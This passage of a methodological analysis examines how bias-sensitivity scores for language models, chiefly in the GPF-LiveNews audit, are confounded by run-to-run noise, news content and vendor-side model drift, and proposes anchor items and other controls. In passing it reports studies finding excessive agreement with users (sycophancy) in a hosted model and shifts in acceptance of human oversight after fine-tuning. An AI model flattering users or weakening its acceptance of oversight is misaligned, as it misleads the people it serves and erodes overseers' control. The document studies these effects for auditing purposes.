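| Prompts | Bundles | Semantic score | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real identities | 3,718 | 0.050 | 0.513 |
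| Same prompt repeated | 504 | 0.014 | 0.492 |
| No identity | 644 | 0.018 | 0.496 |
| Random labels | 1,288 | 0.023 | 0.501 |

Repeated answers to the same prompt have a semantic score of 0.014, so noise makes up about 28% of the usual average of 0.050. The difference, 0.036, is the estimated identity effect.

Haque and colleagues do not explain which answers they compared for the prompts with no identity. With no identities to vary, the natural choice would be repeated answers to one prompt, which would make 0.018 a second estimate of the noise floor. It may be a little higher than the first estimate because the system prompt includes an instruction to describe the impact on "various demographic groups". When the user does not name a group, the groups discussed may differ from one answer to the next.

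Random labels score 0.009 above the repeated runs. The remaining gap of 0.027 between random labels and real identities probably overestimates the effect of social meaning. Answers often repeat the real labels, which differ by whole words, such as "Buddhist" and "Catholic". Random labels such as "Group A" and "Group B" differ only by a one-letter word, which scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer* ignores by default. Two answers that are identical except for their labels would therefore have a distance of zero with random labels, but not with real ones. A fairer control would use invented labels of normal length, or remove all labels from the answers before scoring them.

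The sentiment score hardly changes between conditions. Repeated runs of the same prompt score 0.492, which is 96% of the score with real identities. If the published figure is the range, it depends on how many answers each bundle contains, and Haque and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated each prompt. Subtracting noise isolates an identity effect for cosine distance, but not for a range. Still, these figures give little reason to think that the sentiment score measures anything about identity.

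The noise figures are averages across models, so they cannot correct the score of any one model. The 504 bundles equal 12 times 42, which would fit repeats of every cell for one model in each of the 12 monitoring runs. If so, at least 11 of the 23 models had no repeats. Differences in noise between models could change their ranking. For example, GPT-5 averages 0.032 and Claude-opus-4.6 averages 0.039, but if their noise floors were 0.005 and 0.020, their identity effects would be 0.027 and 0.019, and GPT-5 would be the more sensitive of the two.

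### Noise in the cross-batch standard deviation

A constant noise floor of 0.014 would raise every batch average by 0.014 and leave the cross-batch standard deviation unchanged. But the noise floor may vary from story to story, perhaps because some stories leave the model more choice about what to mention. Suppose the identity effect is 0.036 in all four batches, while the noise is 0.010, 0.012, 0.014 and 0.020. The batch averages are then 0.046, 0.048, 0.050 and 0.056, with a standard deviation of 0.004. That equals the lowest published value, although the model's treatment of the groups has not changed.

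The batch average also varies by chance when the noise floor is constant, because each run produces only one set of answers. If rerunning a bundle changes its score with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the 42 cells vary independently, the batch average has a standard deviation of 0.02 / √42, or about 0.003. For a model with a published standard deviation of 0.004, this chance variation would account for more than half of the variance.

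Independent noise of this sort cannot explain Gemini-2.5-flash's 0.041, which requires many cells to move together. The story could have caused this, as could a change in the model or a rise in the noise floor across the whole batch.

Running every batch twice would separate chance variation from other differences between batches. Half the squared difference between two runs of the same batch estimates the variance due to chance. For example, if one article gives averages of 0.050 and 0.056, the estimate is 0.000018, or a standard deviation of about 0.004. Auditors could average these variance estimates over all articles and subtract the result from the square of StdNews. With only four articles, the remaining variance would be very imprecise and might be negative.

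### How far a bias score can move between runs

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) measured run-to-run variation more directly in *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ*. They wrote a Filipino bias test with 10,576 questions about stereotypes of women and gay people in the Philippines. Many of the questions describe two people without enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The bias score is 1 if the model always picks the person who fits the stereotype and −1 if it always picks the other person. The researchers ran two text-generating models 50 times each with different seeds, whereas earlier tests of this type usually asked each question once.

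On the stereotype that women are emotional, the scores ranged from −1 to 1, so a single run could have suggested a strong bias, no bias or a strong bias in the opposite direction. Over the 50 runs, one model averaged 0.57 and the other 0.22.

On the stereotype that gay people like fashion, design and gossip, many scores lay between 0 and 0.6, but two runs of the model SeaLLMs-v3-7B-Chat scored −1. An auditor who ran the test once would have had a 4% chance of getting such a run. The model's average is 0.07 over all 50 runs and about 0.11 without those two. Gamboa and colleagues report averages over the seeds as their final scores. This makes the estimate of average bias more reliable, but a company could not learn from the average alone how often the model behaves like those two runs.

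### Why a result within the noise does not show fairness

Some audits record a decision instead of comparing texts, and report the flip rate, the share of decisions that change when only the identity changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often decisions change when the input stays the same. They wrote 16 fictional medical cases and ran each one ten times through an agent, a system in which a language model makes a series of decisions about a patient. They compared every pair of runs of the same case on six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. The decision differed in 8.7% of the 4,320 comparisons.

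The noise varied by decision, from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The agent had no criteria for advising caution, so an unclear question may explain part of that high rate. In 75 of the 96 combinations of a case and a decision, the agent made the same decision in all ten runs, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the models with the lowest and highest rates were almost the same size. An average over models, like the one in GPF-LiveNews, could therefore be far from the value for any given model.

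The expected flip rate follows a simple formula. Suppose the agent says yes with probability $p$ for one group and $q$ for another. A flip happens if it says yes only for the first group or only for the second:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\bigr] + (q-p)^2$$

The noise floor is the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree, which is $2p(1-p)$ for the first group and $2q(1-q)$ for the second. The expected flip rate is therefore the average noise floor plus the squared difference between the groups, $(p-q)^2$. This is a special case of the formula for cosine distance. If we write "yes" as the vector (1, 0) and "no" as (0, 1), the cosine distance between two decisions is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ.

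If the probabilities are 0.5 for one group of patients and 0.6 for the other, the noise floors are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49. The squared difference between the probabilities adds 0.01, so the expected flip rate is 0.50. The gap of ten percentage points between the groups therefore raises the flip rate one point above the average noise floor. An auditor who had measured the noise only for the first group would find a flip rate equal to that group's noise floor. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the expected flip rate would be 0.46, below the first group's noise floor of 0.48.

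Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a flip rate within the noise floor is not evidence of fairness. Auditors would need about 9,600 pairs of decisions to estimate a flip rate near 50% to within one percentage point. They would need about 190 decisions per group to estimate, to within ten points, the difference in how often each group gets a yes. Comparing these rates is far more efficient than counting flips when an effect runs in one direction.

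A test of direction can also miss differences between groups that cancel out across cases, as Bellibatlu and colleagues showed in a simulation. Their paired test checked whether changed decisions favoured one group more often than the other. When the probability of a given decision rose by ten points for the same group in all 300 cases, the test detected the effect 94% of the time, but with 16 cases it almost never did. When the probability rose in half of the 300 cases and fell in the other half, the test detected the effect only 5% of the time. Finding such differences requires running each case repeatedly for both groups.

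### Rewording as a second baseline

An identity swap changes a prompt's wording, and repeated runs of the same prompt cannot show how much that alone affects the answers, so Yang and colleagues used paraphrases as their baseline. In a model with 8 billion parameters, gender swaps and paraphrases changed the answers at nearly equal rates of 14% to 15%. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4% for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases, a statistically significant difference. The larger model therefore gave clearer evidence of sensitivity to gender, even though its answers changed about half as often.

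Yang and colleagues also checked whether comparing with repeated runs would have been enough. In the medical study that they retested, the four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language or made the style more colourful. With three questions and two models, this gave 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 were not significant when compared with paraphrases. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for part of the drop. Five of the 120 tests remained significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model and none for gender.

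A paraphrase is a fair baseline only if it changes about as much text as the identity swap. On one medical question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. The random labels in GPF-LiveNews change less text than most of the real labels, so using them as a baseline probably underestimates the effect of wording.

The occupation data show that a real bias can produce a very small flip rate. Yang and colleagues asked models whether 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gender in each one. For Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the model's odds for "professor" by nearly 40% on average. The answers rarely changed because the model usually gave one occupation such a high probability that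 even this shift did not alter its choice.

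## Changes in the news and changes in the model

The largest movements in GPF-LiveNews seem too big to be chance variation between runs, so they probably come from the news or from changes in the models themselves. To see what an auditor would need to measure, we can write the average score of model $m$ in batch $b$ as a sum:

$$a_{m,b} = \mu_m + e_b + r_{m,b} + d_{m,b} + \varepsilon_{m,b}$$

The model's own level, $\mu_m$, is the average it would reach over a very large number of stories if it never changed. The event effect, $e_b$, is how much a story raises or lowers every model's score. A story about immigration might add 0.01, for example. The reaction, $r_{m,b}$, is how far one model departs from that shared effect, perhaps because its training made it unusually cautious about immigration. Drift, $d_{m,b}$, is how much the model's behaviour on the same input has changed since the first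 batch. The last term is the noise between repeated runs.

Only $\mu_m$ stays the same from batch to batch, so the cross-batch standard deviation lumps the other four terms together. If they vary independently, their variances add up:

$$\text{StdNews}^2 \approx \sigma_e^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

If each term had a standard deviation of 0.010, StdNews would be 0.020, and removing drift completely would lower it only to 0.017. The terms may also be related. For example, a vendor might update a model in the week of an election, and the update could hide or exaggerate the effect of the election news.

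### What GPF-LiveNews can separate

Haque and colleagues gave all the models in a batch the same story, so the average across models gives a rough estimate of the event effect. They cannot separate a model's reaction to a story from drift in the model, because each story appeared in only one batch and each vendor's models ran once per batch. If a vendor updated a model between the first and second stories, the result would look like a strong reaction to the second story.

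How far the models could have drifted depends on the time between batches. The appendix gives a single access date, 9 March 2026, for every model. If all four batches ran on that day, the models had only a few hours to drift, and the news is the more likely cause of the movement. However, Haque and colleagues describe their standard deviations as measuring "temporal stability" and do not give a date for each batch. The released files include the time they retrieved each article, which could help settle the question.

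Sorting the news by topic gives the best evidence that content matters. The semantic score averaged 0.039 for topics with little connection to identity, such as sport and weather, and 0.058 for topics such as jobs, immigration and healthcare. If the noise floor is 0.014 for both, the estimated identity effects are 0.025 and 0.044, about three-quarters larger for the identity-related news. With so few stories, though, other features of the articles could explain some of the gap.

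A difference of this size would make sensitivity vary noticeably between batches. If a third of stories are neutral, as in the published split, switching between 0.039 and 0.058 produces a standard deviation of 0.019 × √(1/3 × 2/3), or about 0.009. The eight models with the lowest average sensitivity all varied less than that, so they may respond less to the topic than the average model does. Gemini-2.5-flash varied far more than the average difference between topics would predict.

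If the event effect were the only cause, the scores of all three vendors would rise and fall together. The averages for each vendor and batch do not follow that pattern:

| Vendor | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| Google | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| OpenAI | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.038 |

The batch 4 values are calculated from the vendors' overall averages and could be off by about 0.003. Google's average was highest in the first batch and fell steadily after that, while Anthropic's peaked in the second. From the first batch to the second, Google's average fell by 0.010 and Anthropic's rose by 0.020. An effect of events shared by both vendors cannot alone explain these opposite changes.

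Over all four batches, movement common to the three vendors accounts for about 46% of the variance within vendors. If the vendors moved independently, about a third of the variance would still appear shared by chance, so 46% is weak evidence of a common effect. Without the fourth batch, the figure is only 19%.

The loss of the model that dropped out may explain part of the rise in OpenAI's average after the first batch, but it can't explain all of it. Even if that model had scored zero in the first batch, the other six would have averaged 0.041, still below their later 0.046.

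Google's decline might come from just two of its seven models. Gemini-2.5-flash and Gemini-3.1-pro-preview have the largest standard deviations in the study, 0.041 and 0.036. If each had an unusually high score in the first batch and equal, lower scores in the other three, they would raise Google's first-batch average by about 0.022 compared with the later ones, close to the actual gap of 0.019. Checking this would require each model's score in each batch.

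### Evidence that hosted models drift

Vendors can change a hosted model in many ways without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, storing the model's numbers at lower precision, changes to the system prompt, and different hardware or software. A routing error can also send requests to a wrongly configured server.

Some reported changes are large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of GPT-5, one run shortly after its August launch and the other in early October, both using the same type of access. In the August test, harmful behaviour such as excessive agreement with the user was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. By October, the balance had reversed, while GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same. But the August results came from the original Spiral-Bench project, so differences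 in how the two teams ran the test could explain part of the reversal.

A difference between two dates can also be pure noise. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked a model to rank ten candidate solutions to arithmetic problems. When they repeated 100 identical requests the next day, only 78% of the rankings matched exactly, short of the 99% they had required. To check whether the model had changed overnight, they ran the same requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Rankings varied about as much within a day as between days, so they had no evidence of drift. Five further days and a test of four providers gave nearly the same result, although one of the five days was less stable than the others.

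Drift may affect only a few models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reran the same prompts a month later and found a detectable difference in only 2 of 41 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. But one set of results for Gemini-3.5-flash had shifted by 29 percentage points on identical prompts and had to be collected again.

A change can also affect only part of a model's behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to questions about moral dilemmas in June and August 2026. Anthropic says in its documentation that it does not update the weights behind this model name. The effect of answer order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of asking whether the model opposed an action, rather than whether it approved, stayed at −0.273. The size of the drop is uncertain because it comes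 from only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found similar drops.

An overall average can miss drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used fine-tuning to induce drift. In a preliminary test of seven traits, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight shifted most clearly, but the overall score did not change. The GPF-LiveNews batch average could likewise stay almost constant if an update affected only a few of its 42 cells.

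### A fairness audit repeated after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports a fairness audit run in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with a total of 248,400 calls to models from five providers. Each model acted as a venture capital fund and decided whether to invest in a startup and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied to indicate gender, one of six origins, and an elite or ordinary education. Each test of a model used 216 founder profiles, repeated 25 times each, for 5,400 calls.

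Only one of the four models in the first round, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini sent it identical prompts and found that nine effects of founder characteristics, tested together, had changed significantly (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. The advantage for French names over White American names fell from 0.30 to zero.

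The October round provided a baseline for these changes. In the five weeks since September, the elite advantage had risen only from 0.37 to 0.38. Four of the nine effects changed at least four times as much over the year as over those five weeks. Three others, including gender, changed by similar amounts over both periods, so ordinary variation between runs could explain their change over the year.

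The evidence for any single effect is weak. None of the nine changes was significant on its own once Facchini corrected for multiple tests and allowed for the small number of founder names (36). The 2025 responses also have no record of which model produced them, so OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or replaced it.

Facchini calls the first possibility version drift and the second product drift. Product drift, which also includes the retirement of a model, is easier to document. In October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini-3.8-flash.

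A replacement model can show the same bias in a different form. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the gap grew to 33 points with its 2026 successor. But among founders who received money, the gap in the amount shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen.

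Facchini argues that audit evidence can go out of date even when the bias persists. The elite advantage appeared in all 16 tests of individual models on the original pitch, so it seems to be common to this class of models, but its size and form depended on the model and the date. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year, but the model behind the software may change sooner. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months instead of six.

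Facchini therefore recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes, instead of only at fixed intervals, and wants every response labeled with the model version that produced it. The data do not show how long an audit remains valid, because Facchini could compare only one model under the same name after a year. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds, so the results from those rounds are not an independent test of it.

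Studies of successive releases also find large changes. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on fixed sets of 200 questions from five benchmarks. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, 3.6 times the average in simulations without drift. Fairness scores were the most volatile. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, Qwen's accuracy rose from 41% to 65% and then fell back to 43%. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) asked each of 12 models to invent 10,000 people and found that biases that had declined in one release could return in a later one.

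### How anchor items separate the terms

Auditors can separate news from drift by including anchor items, which they repeat unchanged in every batch alongside the fresh stories. The content of an anchor item stays the same, so only drift or noise should change its score. If $A_{m,b}$ is a model's average score on the anchor items and $F_{m,b}$ its average on fresh stories, then

$$A_{m,b} = \alpha_m + d_{m,b} + \varepsilon_{m,b}$$

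$$F_{m,b} = \mu_m + e_b + r_{m,b} + d_{m,b} + \varepsilon'_{m,b}$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the model's usual level on the anchor items and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are separate noise. Subtracting the change in $A$ from the change in $F$ removes drift.

Suppose a model's fresh score rises from 0.050 to 0.070 between two batches, and its anchor score rises from 0.040 to 0.046. For the average model, the fresh score rises by 0.010 more than the anchor score. Apart from noise, the comparisons give the following results:

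| Comparison | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of the same prompts within a batch | Measured separately | Noise |
| Change in the anchor score | 0.006 | Drift |
| Change in the fresh score minus change in the anchor score | 0.020 − 0.006 = 0.014 | Event effect plus reaction |
| The same difference, averaged over all models | 0.010 | Event effect |
| This model's difference minus the average | 0.014 − 0.010 = 0.004 | Reaction |

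An auditor can use these estimates from many batches to calculate a separate variance for each term. These variances are also the starting point for formal reliability coefficients.

Detecting small changes requires several anchor stories. If random variation in one story's average has a standard deviation of 0.003, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.004, and a drift of 0.006 would not be significant. With four anchor stories, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.002, and the same drift would be significant. Four stories require 1,176 prompts per model in each batch, or twice as many if every prompt runs twice.

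Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from one unchanged model to check that the method finds no difference. Kaplan also advises stating how large a change the test could have missed. In this example, a test with four anchor stories could report "no drift detected" despite a change of about 0.004, which is as large as the lowest published standard deviations.

The order of the prompts matters too. In the October round, Facchini tested six startup pitches and found that the elite advantage varied in size between them. But every model received the pitches in the same order, so a change during the run could have caused some of that variation. Auditors can avoid this problem by mixing anchor and fresh prompts in random order over the same hours.

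This method assumes that drift affects anchor stories and fresh stories equally. A new safety filter might change answers about immigration but not about football. If all the anchor stories were about sport, the auditor would mistake the filter's effect for a reaction to the news. The anchor stories should therefore cover both neutral and identity-related topics, and auditors should check for drift in individual cells as well as in the average.

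Repeating stories also brings back the risk that they end up in a model's training data, and a model with web search may find later reports about the same events. Auditors can keep the anchor stories private and replace them one at a time, running each old story alongside its replacement in at least one batch.

A cheaper test can indicate when to run the full set. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that sends a one-token prompt and records the probabilities the model assigns to its one-token reply. The method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. It works only with services that return these probabilities, and it does not show whether the model has changed how it treats different groups.

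Auditors could still run a partial check on GPF-LiveNews, because Haque and colleagues released their prompts. They could send all four stories on the same day, in random order, to the models that vendors still offer. If Gemini-2.5-flash again scored much higher on one story than on the others, the story would be the likely cause. If it scored about the same on all four, drift or noise would better explain the original result, unless the model has changed since March in a way that removed the story's effect.

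### When the score should change with the news

Some events affect groups differently, and a helpful answer should take that into account. Haque and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the score for a report on US jobs is 0.084 for geography with policy and action, because job prospects and prices differ from place to place, but only 0.031 for religion with worldview and values. A model that scored 0.03 on both the jobs report and a football match would be very stable, but it might be giving everyone the same generic explanation of the jobs report.

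The cross-batch standard deviation does not show whether a model is responding appropriately to changes in the news or behaving erratically. Suppose one model scores 0.035 on two sports stories and 0.055 on two stories about jobs and healthcare. A second model scores 0.035 on one story of each type and 0.055 on the other two. Both models have the same average and standard deviation, but only the first responds consistently to whether the news concerns identity.

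To separate changes in the news from changes in the model, auditors can decide which stories should affect groups differently before seeing the model's answers. They can then report the difference in bias scores between the two types of story separately from the variation within each type. A score that changes from one sports story to another is harder to justify than one that rises from sports stories to healthcare stories.

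A bias score that rises after a relevant news story can still reflect a defect in the model. After a change in the minimum wage, a model might tell a low-paid worker to expect higher pay, which would be useful. It might also assume that a Hispanic user has a low-paid job, which would be a stereotype. Either answer could raise the score, so someone has to read the answers to tell which caused the rise.

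A change on an anchor item needs a different explanation, because the event is the same as before. The change could be an improvement, if the vendor has removed a stereotype from the model's answers, but a company that relies on an earlier audit would still need to know about it.

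## How a model can have a low average and still be unstable

Averaging scores across batches hides how much they vary, whatever causes the variation. Suppose two models both average 0.030 over four batches. Model A scores 0.029, 0.031, 0.030 and 0.030, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Model B scores 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.090, with a standard deviation of 0.040.

Model A's answers differ between groups by the same small amount on every story. Model B gives different groups nearly identical answers about the first three stories, but on the fourth, the average difference across all 42 cells is as large as the difference in the most sensitive single cell of GPF-LiveNews. An auditor who tested both models on one of these stories, chosen at random, would have a 75% chance of finding model B only a third as sensitive as model A.

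Whether model B does more harm overall depends on how harm grows with the score. If harm is proportional to the score, the two models do equal harm. If small differences are nearly harmless and harm grows with the square of the score, model B does about 2.3 times as much harm, because its squared scores average 0.0021 and model A's average 0.0009. If a company had staff read the answers for every story that scored above 0.05, they would read none of model A's answers and a quarter of model B's.

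### How far a low average limits instability

A sensitivity score cannot be negative, so a low average limits how large the standard deviation can be. If four batches have an average score of $m$, their scores add up to $4m$. The standard deviation is largest when one batch scores $4m$ and the other three score zero. The deviations from the mean are then $3m$ for the first batch and $-m$ for each of the others, and their squares add up to $12m^2$. Dividing by $n - 1 = 3$ and taking the square root gives a maximum standard deviation of $2m$. For $n$ batches, the maximum is $m\sqrt{n}$.

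If four batches average 0.030, their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.060. Model B's standard deviation is 0.040, two-thirds of that maximum.

This limit applies to the estimate from four batches. The true standard deviation over many stories can be much larger. For scores between 0 and 1 with a long-run mean of $\mu$, the Bhatia–Davis inequality gives

$$\sigma^2 \le \mu(1 - \mu)$$

When scores lie between 0 and 1, no score is smaller than its square, so the average squared score is at most the mean, $\mu$. The variance is that average minus $\mu^2$, so it is at most $\mu(1 - \mu)$. With a mean of 0.03, the standard deviation can reach √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.17. This happens when a model scores 1 on 3% of stories and 0 on the rest. An audit of four random stories would then have an 89% chance of including none of the stories that scored 1.

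No real model is likely to behave like that, because a score of 1 means that the answers have no words in common. The general form of the inequality allows a more realistic range. If the scores lie between $L$ and $M$, then

$$\sigma^2 \le (M - \mu)(\mu - L)$$

Suppose a model's batch averages all lie between 0.014, the average noise floor in GPF-LiveNews, and 0.15, slightly above the highest average of any model in the separate test of 41 models. If their mean is 0.03, their standard deviation can be as high as √((0.15 − 0.03) × (0.03 − 0.014)), or about 0.044. That is slightly more than the 0.041 of Gemini-2.5-flash, the least stable model in the study, so a model with one of the lowest averages could in principle be just as unstable.

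### Equal averages with unequal stability

In their appendix, Haque and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation for 16 of their 23 models. The last column below is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model | Mean sensitivity | Cross-batch standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
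| GPT-5-mini | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| Claude-opus-4.6 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| Claude-haiku-4.5 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Claude-sonnet-4.5 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.16 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 0.061 | 0.009 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.26 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 0.061 | 0.036 | 0.59 |
| Claude-3-haiku | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.17 |
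| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.074 | 0.041 | 0.55 |
| Claude-3.5-haiku | 0.075 | 0.028 | 0.37 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 0.081 | 0.024 | 0.30 |

Claude-3.5-sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-3.1-pro-preview all average 0.061, but their standard deviations are 0.009, 0.016 and 0.036. The standard deviations of Claude-3.5-sonnet and Gemini-3.1-pro-preview differ by a factor of about four, which barely meets the minimum for a comparison over four batches.

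Haque and colleagues do not publish each model's score in each batch, but the mean and standard deviation suggest possible scores. If a single story caused all the variation, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview would have scored about 0.043 on three stories and 0.115 on the other, while Claude-3.5-sonnet would have scored about 0.057 on three and 0.075 on the other. Gemini-3.1-pro-preview could therefore have been less sensitive than Claude-3.5-sonnet on most stories, even though their averages were equal.

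None of these 16 models is both low on average and unstable, as model B is. The eight models with the lowest averages all have low standard deviations, from 0.004 to 0.007. Models with equal averages did differ in stability, however. Haque and colleagues accordingly warn that a model that "looks moderate on average" may still behave inconsistently. An average of 0.061 is moderate in this study, where the overall average is 0.050.

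The appendix covers only the models with the eight lowest and eight highest averages, among those with enough data. Some models with averages between about 0.043 and 0.054 therefore have no published standard deviation, and one of them could be unstable.

### Why the standard deviation rises with the mean

In the table, models with higher averages tend to have higher standard deviations. The correlation is 0.80, although the table leaves out the models in the middle, which probably exaggerates it. The pattern may arise because a story changes a model's score by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. If a story raises every score by 20%, a score of 0.03 rises by 0.006 and a score of 0.08 rises by 0.016.

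Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes this effect. The ratio is 0.15 for Claude-3.5-sonnet and 0.59 for Gemini-3.1-pro-preview. If each story only multiplied all models' scores by the same factor, every model would have about the same ratio. The eight models with the lowest averages have similar ratios, from 0.10 to 0.19. Three of the other eight are also in this range, but the remaining five range from 0.26 to 0.59. These five models are therefore unstable even for their level of sensitivity.

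Chance can also link the mean and standard deviation columns when a model reacts strongly to a rare kind of story. Suppose a model scores 0.025 on nine stories out of ten and 0.125 on the tenth. Its true mean is then 0.035 and its true standard deviation 0.030. Most four-story audits miss the rare kind and give a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of zero. If it appears once, both figures are 0.050. A four-batch table would therefore almost never show the model's true combination of a low mean and a high standard deviation, so the absence of a model like B from GPF-LiveNews is weak evidence that no such model exists.

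The ratio is useful alongside the standard deviation but cannot replace it. The ratio becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, so a model with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.002 has a ratio of 1, although its answers hardly differ between groups on any story. The ratio also depends on the noise floor, because constant noise raises the mean but not the standard deviation. Subtracting the average noise of 0.014 from the means raises the ratio from 0.13 to 0.24 for Gemini-3-flash-preview, but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for Claude-3.5-sonnet, which reverses their order.

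Small disagreements within the study matter less. The main text gives Claude-3.5-haiku a mean of 0.076 instead of 0.075, and Gemini-2.5-flash 0.073 instead of 0.074. Using the main text's figures for both columns changes the ratio from 0.37 to 0.39 for Claude-3.5-haiku and from 0.30 to 0.28 for Gemini-2.0-flash-lite. Rounding is a bigger problem for the steadiest models. A published 0.004 could be anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045, so the ratio for Gemini-3-flash-preview could be between 0.11 and 0.15.

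### How signed scores cancel

The GPF-LiveNews score measures how far answers differ but not in which direction, so high scores on different stories cannot cancel out. Many other bias scores can be positive or negative. The FilBBQ score, for example, is positive for stereotyped answers and negative for answers that go against the stereotype. With these scores, a model can have a low average even if its results vary as much as the scale allows, because positive and negative scores cancel. A model that alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 averages zero.

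In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, for example, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) tested six models on BBQ questions about people who differ in both race and gender, or in both race and social class. On the race and gender questions whose correct answer is "unknown", Llama-3 answered wrongly 76% of the time, yet its bias score was only 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is the error rate multiplied by the difference between the share of wrong answers that were stereotyped and the share that were not. That difference was therefore about 0.01 / 0.76 = 0.013, so about 51% of the wrong answers were stereotyped.

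They also ran a sample of 448 questions 20 times each. Llama-3 gave its most common answer in only 73% of runs on average, compared with 99.7% for Gemma-3. The sample included 112 questions that implied wrongdoing, such as who stole something, but didn't give enough information to answer. Llama-3 gave a stereotyped answer to each of these at least once, while Claude-Sonnet-4 never gave one.

Even a model that gave a stereotyped answer only 20% of the time would do so at least once in 20 runs on 99% of questions. The result therefore shows that Llama-3 could give a stereotyped answer to any of these questions, but not how often. Still, Llama-3 is a real model with a bias score near zero and unstable behaviour, although the instability here is between runs of the same question rather than between batches of news.

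Opposite biases can also cancel out between groups. *WinoQueer-NL* (Beuk and Spanakis, 2026) tested models on pairs of Dutch sentences that differed only in whether they applied a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ identity or to a straight or cisgender one. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about the LGBTQ+ identity, so 50 means no overall preference. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 50.5 over nine identities, but it scored 95.9 for non-binary people and 19.2 for gay people. On average, the nine scores were 13 points away from 50.

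Beuk and Spanakis note that a low score for gay people could reflect a bias in the opposite direction, or just how common the Dutch words for "gay" and "straight" are. The average also depends on the mix of identities. Weighting every sentence pair equally, instead of every identity, lowers the same model's average to 46.3, because nearly half the pairs concern the broad labels "queer" and "LGBTQ". If one batch contained only pairs about non-binary people and the next only pairs about gay people, the score would fall from 96 to 19 without any change in the model.

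An average can also hide a change in the model. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 compressed versions, which store the models' numbers with fewer bits. In tests where the overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of responses still switched between biased and unbiased. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. The original model's uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as its confident ones. A vendor that compresses a hosted model to save money could therefore change how it treats particular groups, and an auditor who tracked only the average would not notice.

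The wording of a test can have a similar effect. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports scores for 22 ways of constructing BBQ prompts, with five runs of each. The construction explained most of the variation in the scores and sometimes reversed the direction of the bias. When the direction reverses, averaging over wordings would bring the score closer to zero, but a user who writes in one particular way would still encounter the bias.

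### Measuring size as well as direction

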